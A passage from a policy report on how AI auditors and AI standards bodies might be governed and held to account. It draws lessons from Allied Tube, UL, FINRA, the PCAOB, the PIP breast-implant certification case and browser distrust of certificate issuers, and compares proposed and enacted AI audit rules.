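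Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel tubing, agreed with other steel interests to pack the meeting. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic. Allied recruited 155 of them, including a sales director's wife. The group paid more than $100,000 in membership fees and expenses. At the meeting, its leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when and how to vote. None of the recruits spoke to explain their opposition, and few had the technical papers needed to follow the discussion.

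The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted against it, the other voters favoured plastic by 390 to 164. Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which refused to change the result because the steel group had circumvented the rules but not broken them.

A jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples. Allied argued that the association was like a legislature, which companies are free to lobby, since many governments copied its code into law. The Court disagreed, describing the people who had imposed the restriction as "unaccountable to the public and without official authority" and noting that many of them stood to gain from it. Obeying the association's rules was no defence either, because the rules lacked safeguards against this kind of bias.

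The association's openness made the scheme possible. If ANSI's one-third limit had applied to the final vote, the steel group could have filled at most a third of the seats, however many people it recruited. An AI body could also close its list of voters before publishing a proposal, require voters to disclose who paid for them to attend, and count a company, its subsidiaries and its paid consultants as one interest.

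Good motives would not have solved the problem. The jury found that the steel group had acted partly because it genuinely believed plastic was unsafe, and there was scientific reason to fear that plastic would give off toxic fumes in a fire. Developers of closed AI models could be in the same position if they voted on a rule that every developer must be able to withdraw a model after release. They may sincerely think the rule necessary, but it would also remove some of their competitors, because a company that lets people download its models cannot withdraw them. People who sell neither kind of model should therefore have the deciding votes and should have to give written reasons.

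### Underwriters Laboratories

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the best-known product tester in the United States, began with money from insurers. In 1893 they hired William Merrill, an electrical engineer, to investigate fire risks from the electric lights at the Chicago World's Fair. Merrill opened a laboratory in Chicago the next year. Manufacturers' testing fees later replaced the insurers' support. For most of the twentieth century, UL both wrote safety standards and charged manufacturers to test products against them.

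UL moved its testing business into a for-profit company in 2012 and has consisted of three organisations since 2022. UL Research Institutes, a nonprofit, does safety research. UL Standards & Engagement, also a nonprofit, writes the standards. UL Solutions, the for-profit company, tests and certifies products for a fee, and its shares have traded on the New York Stock Exchange since April 2024.

Under this arrangement, researchers can study a hazard without the sales department's approval, and a committee drawn from many organisations votes on each standard. Rival laboratories can also test products against UL's standards, though they could not do so on equal terms until the US government intervened. Federal workplace rules used to name two approved testers, UL and Factory Mutual. After a smaller laboratory sued, the government set up a programme in 1988 through which any competent laboratory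 could qualify.

But the three organisations still have financial ties. UL Standards & Engagement owned the testing company, UL Solutions, before the flotation, received the roughly $950 million from the share sale, and kept nearly all the votes. It therefore gains when UL Solutions does well, and if it adds an expensive test to a standard, UL Solutions can sell that test. Competition reduces the temptation to do this, since other laboratories will take some of the work, and the voting committee may object. Selling the remaining shares and investing the money elsewhere would remove most of the temptation. Manufacturers would still choose and pay their testers, however, so the auditee-pays problem would remain.

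Other standards bodies have different sources of income. ASME, for example, earns money from publications about its codes. A body that depends on these sales needs many people to use its standards, which could make it reluctant to write strict ones. It also has a reason to charge people to read its standards, which is awkward when they are meant to protect people who haven't bought them.

### How FINRA works

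The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) supervises brokerage firms in the United States. It is a private nonprofit funded by its members' fees, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* explains, but a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it.

Federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), so a brokerage that dislikes an inspection can't take its fees to a more lenient regulator, the way a company can switch to a more lenient auditor. Member firms can still put pressure on FINRA together. Of the usual 22 board seats, ten go to people from the industry, eleven to members of the public without significant ties to it, and one to FINRA's chief executive. Firms elect seven of the ten industry representatives, with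 separate seats for small, medium and large firms. If all 22 board members vote, the industry representatives need at least two other votes for a majority.

When FINRA wants a new rule, it submits a proposal to the SEC, which normally publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it. Some minor rules take effect at once. The SEC can also change FINRA's existing rules and overturn its penalties, and a firm that disagrees with the SEC can go to court.

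FINRA can fine, suspend or expel its members, and it typically bars or suspends hundreds of individual brokers a year. Critics think it is too gentle with large firms. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, who has said that some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules. Whistleblowers have accused FINRA of doing little about problem brokers at major firms. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but did not use it in the first year. The consultancy SLCG found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG has an interest in finding misconduct because it advises law firms that litigate over securities, but it used public records that others can check.

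The SEC's role is also part of the legal basis for FINRA's power. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The US Constitution limits how far Congress can let a private organisation decide who may stay in business. An AI standards body with compulsory powers would probably need a government overseer for the same reason.

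### Two plans for an AI standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI standards body modelled on FINRA. The body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, then test those models for dangers such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". Read literally, this sets a maximum, so a developer could share its model just one day before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before being offered in the United States.

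Hassabis wanted the body to start work before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The heads of Microsoft, Block and Box endorsed the idea, Kahn reports, and Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar body under the SEC. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission already oversees a body of this kind for futures brokers, so Kahn's claim that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to oversee them is too strong.

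The White House plan then stalled. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on September 24 that the three companies were going ahead, without government oversight, with a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to the fullest retelling of that report, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the body would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, work out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and decide who is qualified to audit developers.

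| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory | Voluntary at first; later a condition of selling frontier models in the US | Undecided |
| Funding | Members' fees | Mostly from industry | Not described |
| Board | More public than industry members | To include independent experts and open-source representatives, in unstated numbers | Candidates for the top jobs under discussion |
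| Who approves its rules | SEC | Federal oversight, by an agency that Hassabis does not name | No government body |
| Who does the checking | FINRA's own examiners | The body and federal laboratories, with help from outside auditors | Outside testers, and perhaps the body itself |
| Power over companies | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Could keep a model off the US market once tests are compulsory | Not set out |

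The planned Authority's standards would be voluntary, according to *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, a Hong Kong news report by 信報財經新聞. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the most recent account of the Authority's progress, reports that as of September 28 the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), but the details of the Authority come from unnamed people whom The Information interviewed.

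### Power over the auditors

The Authority's most important power could be deciding who may audit. At present, an auditor that upsets one developer may lose one client. If developers control the body that certifies auditors, that auditor could lose its certification and with it all its clients. An auditor with four clients worth $2 million each would then risk losing $8 million, instead of $2 million, by reporting honestly on one of them.

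The developers could exclude critics without openly punishing them, by setting rules that might sound reasonable. For example, they could require every auditor to employ people with recent experience at a frontier company, or to carry more insurance than a small research group can afford. Accreditors in the ISO system have to satisfy accreditors from other countries, but the reported plan mentions nobody who would check the Authority.

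Some of the people under discussion could easily have overlapping roles. According to 李's report, the working group had considered Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, as scientific advisers, but had not yet formally approached everyone on its list. Barnes knows as much as anyone about evaluating AI, but METR is an obvious candidate for certification, so she would be advising the body that sets the conditions for certifying her own organization. She could advise on tests and stay out of decisions about auditors.

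A safer arrangement would leave certification to an existing accreditor, or to a separate committee where developers cannot vote. Developers could still comment on whether a requirement is practical.

### The case for an industry body

Developers have more experience of their own models than anyone else, and most of the money and computing power needed to test them. Hassabis argues that industry funding would let the body attract first-rate technical staff. A government agency may struggle to recruit such people. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests some models, but members of the Authority's working group reportedly doubt that it has the resources to keep up. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, according to Kahn, and the administration had already replaced its first choice for the post because he once worked for Anthropic.

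An industry body could also start without waiting for Congress and update its tests often. Hassabis suggests updating them every quarter at first. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who has generally opposed regulating technology, thought the idea better than direct government regulation of frontier AI. Hassabis hoped in July to have a body running within months, but the later plan could slip into 2027 even though it no longer has to wait for a federal overseer.

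Developers could still contribute this expertise if they lost control of the votes. They could propose tests, explain how their systems work and correct errors, as companies do when a government agency writes a rule. Hassabis's own plan moves in this direction, since the body would consult developers on its first tests but eventually write secret tests without them.

### What the critics say

Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told a trade publication that self-regulation "is not viable" and would inevitably create conflicts of interest. FINRA's record with large firms gives this some support, even though public members outnumber industry members on its board and a federal agency oversees it. A body without either safeguard would be easier for its members to control.

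Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against an AI standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). 李 attributes the failure of the White House plan to opposition from Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Stan says that a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. Both accounts may be true. Meta competes with all three founders, so its opposition may reflect a wish to avoid scrutiny, a reasonable fear that they will write the rules against it, or both.

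The Authority is not expected to cover Meta or many open-source developers in its first round of assessments. That spares them the work of being assessed, but the founders could settle the definition of a frontier model, the tests and the auditors' qualifications before anyone else joins. Some people in the industry worry that the standards will become a barrier to entry. Hassabis would put open-source representatives on the board, which would help if they had enough votes to affect its decisions.

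Other critics worry more that the body would be too weak. Kahn reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio understands the practical case for starting with voluntary rules but wants independent audits and a clear plan for making the rules compulsory. In July, Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further and called for a federal agency with the power to block model releases from the agency's first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic has since joined a plan that does not include this power.

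Another gap is that foreign developers may not submit to an American body. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* raises this doubt and notes that the only incentive Hassabis offers them is access to the US market. A purely voluntary body couldn't offer that incentive. Kahn adds that neither approach would cover a model that a government builds for its own use.

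Developers may also be able to choose among standards. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes another project, Appia, that will write specifications for third parties to use when checking models and applications. Several projects can divide the work sensibly, but if their standards overlap, a company could pick the one that is easiest to meet.

### When a voluntary standard gains force

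The boiler and wiring codes were voluntary too. They gained power when states copied them into law, insurers refused to cover buildings that didn't comply, and inspectors rejected products that didn't meet them. An AI standard could gain power in the same way if, for example, large customers accepted only certified models. The Authority's founders would then have written rules that others could not avoid, although no legislature had given them that job. Governments and large customers could insist on balanced voting and a working appeals process before they adopt any of the Authority's standards.

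The founders have a legal reason to accept this. In *Allied Tube*, the Supreme Court observed that an agreement on a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or buy certain products. Rivals who make such agreements can break antitrust law. Hassabis's idea that the body might coordinate a slowdown is especially risky without government backing. The 2004 Standards Development Organization Advancement Act protects standards bodies from triple damages if they tell the government about their work and follow principles much like ANSI's, but it does not protect the companies that take part.

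Even without a law, the founders could make it harder for themselves to leave. Each could sign a contract to remain a member for five years, deposit several years' fees in advance, and publish any finding that it had failed to meet a standard. A company could still break the contract, but it would lose the deposit and its departure would be public.

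## How an auditor is held to account

Even when a standards body writes good rules for AI auditors, an auditor can ignore them or do careless work. Someone has to find the failure, correct it and make the auditor bear some of the consequences. People with a stake in the audit need different things from it, so they will disagree about how to do this.

| Participant | What it needs from an audit body | Who may lose by it |
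|---|---|---|
| Developer | A chance to answer findings before publication, and protection for its secrets | Customers, who wait longer and learn less |
| Customer | A clear, current report on the product it is buying | The developer, whose faults become public |
| Affected people, such as rejected job applicants | A way to complain and get a reasoned answer | The developer, if the answer reveals how its system works |
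| Regulator | The evidence behind the report | The auditor, if developers tell it less as a result |
| Competitor | The same tests and deadlines as everyone else | Customers who want tests tailored to one product |

If an auditor gives a developer 30 days to dispute a serious fault before warning customers, they will keep using a faulty system during that time. An immediate warning would protect them, but a mistaken one can badly damage a company, as ASME's letter about boiler controls did to Hydrolevel. An auditor could warn at once about dangers to life or health, and hear the developer's response before publishing anything else. It should announce this rule before it finds any faults, because afterwards each side will argue for whatever rule suits it.

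The regulator's need for evidence is hard to reconcile with the developer's need for secrecy. Developers that talk to an auditor voluntarily will probably tell it less if a regulator can read its files. A law requiring developers to answer the auditor's questions would reduce this problem, but whoever sets up a voluntary scheme has to choose between candour from developers and the regulator's oversight of the auditor.

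### Complaints and appeals

An appeal is a request for the auditor to change a decision, and it usually comes from the audited company. Anyone can make a complaint. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to have procedures for both, and the people who handle an appeal can't have done the audit or made the decision. Anyone unhappy with the answer can go to the accreditor.

Appeals mostly correct audits that were too strict, because a developer that wrongly passes has no reason to appeal. An auditor that faces no other challenge will learn that only strict findings cause trouble. Complaints from customers and affected people could counter this pressure to be lenient. But a rejected job applicant may not know that an AI system read the application, and is even less likely to know who audited the system.

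In 2022, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini published *Who Audits the Auditors?*, an early study of the people who audit algorithms. They listed 438 individuals and 189 organisations in or near the field, received 152 responses to an anonymous survey, and interviewed ten leading practitioners. They found no common rule on what auditors should disclose or whether they should consult the people a system might harm. They recommended requiring companies to disclose key parts of audit findings for peer review, telling people when an algorithm is used to make decisions about them, and directly involving those most at risk of harm in the audit.

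Disclosure has improved since then, at least for some of the largest developers. METR has published assessments that contradict a developer, and it states whether redactions affect its conclusions. The 2022 study also suggested considering accreditation, which now exists for certifiers of AI management systems. Affected people have gained less, as recent agreements between developers and evaluators deal mainly with access, secrecy and publication. CDT warned in September 2026 that a badly built system of AI assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

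An audit body could start by requiring anyone who uses a certified system to name the auditor when telling people about a decision. It could also publish how many complaints it received and upheld, and how long it took to answer them.

### Reinspection of audit files

A body that reinspects audits can open an auditor's files without waiting for a complaint, so it can find failures that nobody has noticed. The PCAOB, the US audit regulator that Congress created after Enron, does this for auditors of public companies. It gets most of its money from a fee on public companies and brokerage firms that varies with their size, so an audit firm cannot punish it by withholding payment.

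According to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*, the PCAOB annually inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients and inspects smaller ones once every three years. Its staff choose some audits because they look risky and others at random, and the firm has no say in which. They read the working papers and question the people who did the audit.

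The usual measure of a firm's performance is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, which normally means that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. In its report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) cautions that such a deficiency does not necessarily mean that the client's accounts are materially wrong. Reinspection can therefore catch a careless auditor whose conclusion happened to be right, which a lawsuit is unlikely to do because a plaintiff has to show harm.

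For the Big Four, the largest audit firms, this share rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The next two firms, Grant Thornton and BDO, did much worse in 2025, at 33% and 34% (Flook, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, 2026). Inspectors also found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined that year (Bloomberg Tax, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026).

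The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from an industry group, treats the fall as a sign of meaningful progress. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) is more sceptical. At Ernst & Young, inspectors found serious deficiencies in 18 of 64 audits in 2024 and 3 of 64 in 2025. The post puts the odds of such a change happening by chance at 1 in 6,000.

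The post suggests that the firms may have persuaded the PCAOB's board, or the SEC above it, to drop some findings. A firm has 30 days to dispute a draft report with the board, and can then ask the SEC to review the final version. The four reports on 2024 inspections all had the same date, but those for 2025 were spread over nine weeks, which would fit a dispute with one or more firms. The post acknowledges that this is speculation, because the law keeps the process secret.

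The calculation shows that something other than luck changed, but this could have been the choice of files, since inspectors pick some of them based on risk. A low rate is also less surprising given that it was 12% in 2020. Better audits, easier files and more lenient inspectors would all reduce the rate, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. If the law allowed it, the PCAOB could partly answer this by publishing how many draft findings its board removes each year.

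The firms' weaknesses can stay secret too. When PCAOB inspectors criticise a firm's general system of quality control, the board publishes the criticism only if the firm fails to address it to the board's satisfaction within 12 months (PCAOB, 2026). This gives the firm a strong reason to fix the problem, but its clients may not hear about it in the meantime.

The PCAOB has come under pressure. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced all but one of its board members. The PCAOB still inspects audit firms, and *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) describes an October 2026 staff report that found audit quality had kept improving across a broad range of firms. *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (Cohn, 2026) reports on changes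 outlined by the new chair, Demetrios Logothetis. The fee on public companies protects the inspectors from the audit firms but not from the SEC, which approves their budget.

Someone reinspecting an AI audit would need the developer's help. A company's accounts for 2025 stay the same after they are audited, but a developer may have replaced the model since the audit. Unless the developer keeps the audited version, the inspector can check the paperwork but not repeat the tests.

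### Loss of accreditation

An accreditor can suspend a certifier, limit the kinds of work it may do, or withdraw its accreditation. It usually acts after a bad reassessment or a complaint. A certifier that loses its accreditation can't issue accredited certificates, so its clients have to go elsewhere. In a field with few qualified auditors, they may find nobody, and an accreditor that foresees this will hesitate to withdraw accreditation. Limiting the certifier's work is easier. For example, a certifier that mishandled the audit of a hiring system could lose the right to certify hiring systems but still certify billing systems.

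The threat also has little effect if nobody checks an auditor's status. In *concerns about Princeton Audit Group's auditing status*, a message to a Mozilla forum, Reardon (2022) reported that the audit firm appeared to have had no licence since June 2021. That November, it had audited TrustCor, a company that issued website certificates. More than a year passed before Reardon raised the matter. Buyers' software could check an auditor's status automatically if accreditors recorded suspensions in a public log.

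Removal from California's register of AI auditors would be a similar sanction. Evaluators without any accreditation or registration can't be sanctioned this way, so holding them to account requires other means.

### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold nearly a million defective breast implants around the world between 2001 and 2010. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* puts the number of victims at 400,000. To save money, PIP had filled many of the implants with an unapproved silicone gel. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, and PIP went bankrupt the same month. Many of the women then sought compensation from PIP's certifier, the German firm TÜV Rheinland.

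Under EU law, PIP could not sell its implants until they had been assessed by a "notified body", a certifier that a member state has registered with the European Commission. According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, PIP's certifier, TÜV, had to inspect the company's quality system, examine the implants' design file, and make sure that PIP kept following the approved system. TÜV carried out eight assessments between 1998 and 2008, all by appointment, and PIP passed each time. Employees hid the unapproved gel when they knew that auditors were coming.

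Elisabeth Schmitt, a patient in Germany, claimed €40,000 from TÜV. She argued that it would have uncovered the fraud if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices. German judges asked the EU's highest court what the law required. *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, examine products or read business records. But if there is evidence that a product may break the rules, it must take all the steps needed to meet its obligations.

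The Court of Justice also held that the certifier's work is meant to protect patients. A lower German court had thought it served only to get products onto the market. The Court left the question of when a careless certifier owes patients compensation to each country's law. Schmitt lost her case in Germany later that year.

The French courts had to decide whether TÜV had missed a warning sign. According to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, PIP removed its purchases of unapproved gel from its computer records but did not falsify the entries for the approved gel. Those entries showed that PIP bought no approved gel in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department at their audits from November 2004 onwards.

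The judges upheld the finding that this mismatch was an obvious anomaly and justified a surprise visit, which would have uncovered the fraud. Asking the gel's supplier would also have confirmed the problem. Some years earlier, Verbruggen and van Leeuwen had described false invoices that made PIP's purchases of approved gel look normal, which would have made the fraud much harder to spot. The court's account is probably more reliable because it draws on the criminal investigation. A comparable warning for an AI auditor would be a developer billing for more tokens in a month than its chips could have generated.

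TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) argues that PIP deceived TÜV too, and that TÜV's job was to verify procedures, not to test products. The criminal courts treated TÜV as a victim of the fraud, but a certifier can be deceived by its client and still be careless towards the client's customers.

Compensation has been slow and uneven. A court in Toulon first held TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015. In a separate case, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, in *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), accepted claims from 13,456 women and confirmed provisional payments of €3,000 each. It rejected claims from another 6,205 because their documents did not show that they had the certified implant model. Thirteen women later won an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters'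 *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

The May 2023 judgment made TÜV's breach of duty final but reopened the question of which period it must pay for. The lower court had counted from April 2001, before the fraud began. On the same day, the Cour de cassation struck down a Paris ruling that had counted only from September 2006 and so excluded several hundred women. It sent both questions to an appeal court in Lyon. Two rulings in 2024 again accepted that a certifier can be liable for failing to make surprise inspections (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025).

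### How much liability is enough

Liability should be large enough that a false clean report costs an auditor more, on average, than an honest one. In the earlier example of an auditor with a $2 million client, an honest report cost the auditor $1 million on average, and a false one had a 2% chance of being exposed. Exposure would have to cost the auditor more than $50 million to make leniency unprofitable, because 2% of $50 million is $1 million. If reinspection raises the chance of exposure to 10%, a loss of just over $10 million is enough. A regulator that reinspects more files can therefore set smaller penalties, which matters because a small auditor can't pay more than it has.

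Heavy liability can also harm careful auditors. If all 13,456 women in the Aix case received the average that the 13 women won, TÜV would owe about €223 million, although those 13 may not be typical. If a careful AI auditor still missed a serious fault in 1% of its audits and had to pay $200 million each time, it would have to add $2 million to the price of every audit, which many developers would refuse to pay.

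Some auditors would then leave the market. Others would narrow their scope, for example by certifying that a safety policy exists without giving an opinion on whether the safeguards work. Such a report would carry less risk for the auditor but be less useful to the customer.

The French judgments support holding a certifier liable for ignoring evidence in front of it, but not for every fault it fails to find. An AI law could make this explicit by requiring auditors to follow their own test plan, read the developer's incident reports and investigate contradictions in the records. These duties would apply whatever the contract said. The law could cap damages for carelessness and require auditors to carry insurance up to the cap, but leave damages uncapped for reports the auditor knew were false.

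A cap on the auditor's liability would leave some victims without full compensation, so the developer should remain liable for the rest. That is little help if the developer has gone bankrupt, as PIP had, which is a reason to make developers carry insurance as well.

### When browsers reject an audited company

Relying parties can also refuse to accept an audit. Companies that issue website certificates need a clean audit every year to stay on the browsers' lists of trusted issuers. The issuer's managers declare that the company follows the rules, and the auditor tests the declaration. Unmitigated Risk's *What Does CPA Canada Have to Do With the WebPKI Anyway?* warns that a clean report shows only that the issuer has met the minimum.

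In 2016 Mozilla stopped trusting new certificates from WoSign, a Chinese issuer that had been backdating them. According to Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016), WoSign did this to get round a deadline for retiring an outdated security method, and it had also bought another issuer, StartCom, without telling Mozilla. Representatives of the two issuers denied both charges until Mozilla had enough data to prove them.

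WoSign's auditor, Ernst & Young Hong Kong, had failed to catch several rule breaches the year before, according to SecurityWeek. Mozilla said it would no longer accept audits from that office but did not ban Ernst & Young's other offices. Mozilla can also file public complaints against auditors, but its *CA/Auditor Compliance* says that auditors need not reply, because some firms strictly control what employees may say in public.

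Chrome took a similar step in 2025 against two more issuers, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cites a pattern of rule breaches and unmet promises to improve. Chrome rejected only certificates issued after July 31, 2025, so websites had until their existing ones expired to find another supplier. A buyer of AI services could likewise refuse a discredited auditor's new reports at once and give suppliers some months to replace the old ones.

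Auditors seem to find few of the rule breaches by web certificate issuers. Unmitigated Risk's *Introducing the WebPKI Observatory* reports that the staff who run browsers' lists of trusted issuers found 52% of the known breaches, external automated tools found 14%, and the issuers themselves found 9%. That leaves at most a quarter for auditors and everyone else combined.

Refusing to accept an auditor's work is quick and needs no court, but AI has no equivalent of the browser makers to enforce the refusal. A large insurer or a government purchasing department would come closest. It would have to give its reasons and let the auditor respond, because it can be wrong or have its own motives for preferring another auditor.

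### An auditor misses a known fault

Suppose a developer sells a model that scores job applications, and an accredited auditor certifies it as fair. The developer's fault tracker has 5,000 entries, 40 of which report that the model gives lower scores to people who took a career break because of illness. The auditor reads 25 entries at random and sees none of the 40.

In May, a rejected applicant complains to the auditor, whose name was in the employer's letter. The auditor answers that its certificate covered only sex and race. The applicant takes the complaint to the accreditor, which reopens the audit file. A random sample of 25 would miss all 40 reports about 82% of the time, so the sample alone does not prove carelessness. But the developer had labelled all 40 "discrimination". The auditor's test plan called for reading every entry with that label, and nothing in the file suggests that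 anyone did.

The accreditor bars the auditor from certifying hiring tools for a year and asks another firm to repeat a random sample of the auditor's earlier audits. The auditor suspends the model's certificate. The developer appeals, arguing that the fault is minor, and someone who had no part in the audit hears the appeal. The suspension stays in force during the appeal, so employers know there is a dispute.

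Several applicants sue the auditor. The unread reports help their case, as the gel purchases helped PIP's patients, by showing that the auditor had a warning and ignored it. But the applicants must also prove that the lower score caused them a loss. Someone who would have ranked 80th out of 300 anyway probably can't, so the damages may be small even if the model scored thousands of people unfairly.

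An insurer that covers many of the employers then stops accepting new reports on hiring tools from the auditor and gives its clients six months to replace existing ones. This may cost the auditor more than the lawsuit, and it happens sooner.

All of this started with a complaint from the applicant, who probably would not have known where to send it if the employer's letter had not named the auditor. Without the complaint, an accreditor that reopened a random tenth of its auditors' files each year would have had only a one-in-ten chance of choosing this file.

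## What current laws and agreements require of AI auditors

New York City has required outside audits of hiring tools since 2023. Most other rules for AI auditors are newer, and many have not taken effect, so the city's law is the best evidence of how such rules work in practice.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Local Law 144 of 2021 covers software that scores or ranks candidates for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days in advance.

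The city's rules describe an independent auditor as one "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment". They exclude anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor also can't work for the employer or the tool's vendor, or hold a financial stake in either. The auditor needs no licence and can take a job with the vendor as soon as the audit ends.

The audit is mostly arithmetic. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor calculates the share of candidates the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. US federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish the 0.75 and keep using the tool. The calculation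 also leaves out age and disability, so it would miss a tool that marks people down for a career break because of illness.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Under New York City's rules, the law applies only if the tool's output alone determines the decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human's conclusion. Each employer judges for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders can't tell exempt employers from those ignoring the law.

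The law gives auditors no right to data from employers and vendors. In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people involved in these audits and found that auditors also struggled to get this data.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, concluded that the city's enforcement was ineffective. The city department responsible had relied on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the comptroller's staff called the city's hotline about hiring tools, three-quarters of their calls went to the wrong place. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one breach, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches at the same companies. This suggests that the number of complaints was a poor measure of how many employers were complying.

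### The main rules compared

In the table, "not specified" means the text doesn't address the point. The White House accord column reflects the commitments the White House published in December 2026.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House accord | New York City Local Law 144 | EU AI Act (notified bodies) | EU Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | Developer | Not specified | Developer | Not specified | Provider of the AI system | Platform |
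| Who pays? | Developer may; fee can't depend on the result | Auditee may; an IVO's fee can't depend on the result | Developer, by implication | Not specified | Provider | Platform; fee can't depend on the result |
| Who licenses the auditor? | Not specified | State registers auditors and designates IVOs | Not specified | Not specified | National authority | Not specified |
| Which ties are barred? | A financial interest of either in the other | Interests likely to impair independence; auditing one's own work; some recent or prospective jobs with the auditee | Not specified | Work on the tool; a job with, or financial stake in, the employer or vendor | Ties to the provider or its competitors; consultancy | Related non-audit work within a year before or after; more than ten years as auditor |
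| What access does the auditor get? | All materials reasonably necessary | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Documents and data; the model itself as a last resort | All relevant data and premises; answers to questions |
| What is public? | Summary and redacted report | Auditor's details and methods, not its findings | Not specified | Summary of results | Certificate details, for some systems | Redacted report and the platform's response |
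| Who can punish the auditor? | Not specified | State can remove it from the register or end its designation | Not specified | Not specified | National authority can suspend or withdraw its status | Not specified |

None of these laws and agreements requires anyone to audit an AI company's bills. A customer with a complaint like Ben_B's has to rely on ordinary contract and consumer law.

### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

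The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first US law to require outside audits of frontier developers. It passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

The audit duty begins in January 2028. It applies to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year. Each company must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in one incident. The plan must describe, among other things, how the company tests for such risks, protects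 its unreleased models and handles incidents. Every year, an outside auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with these duties.

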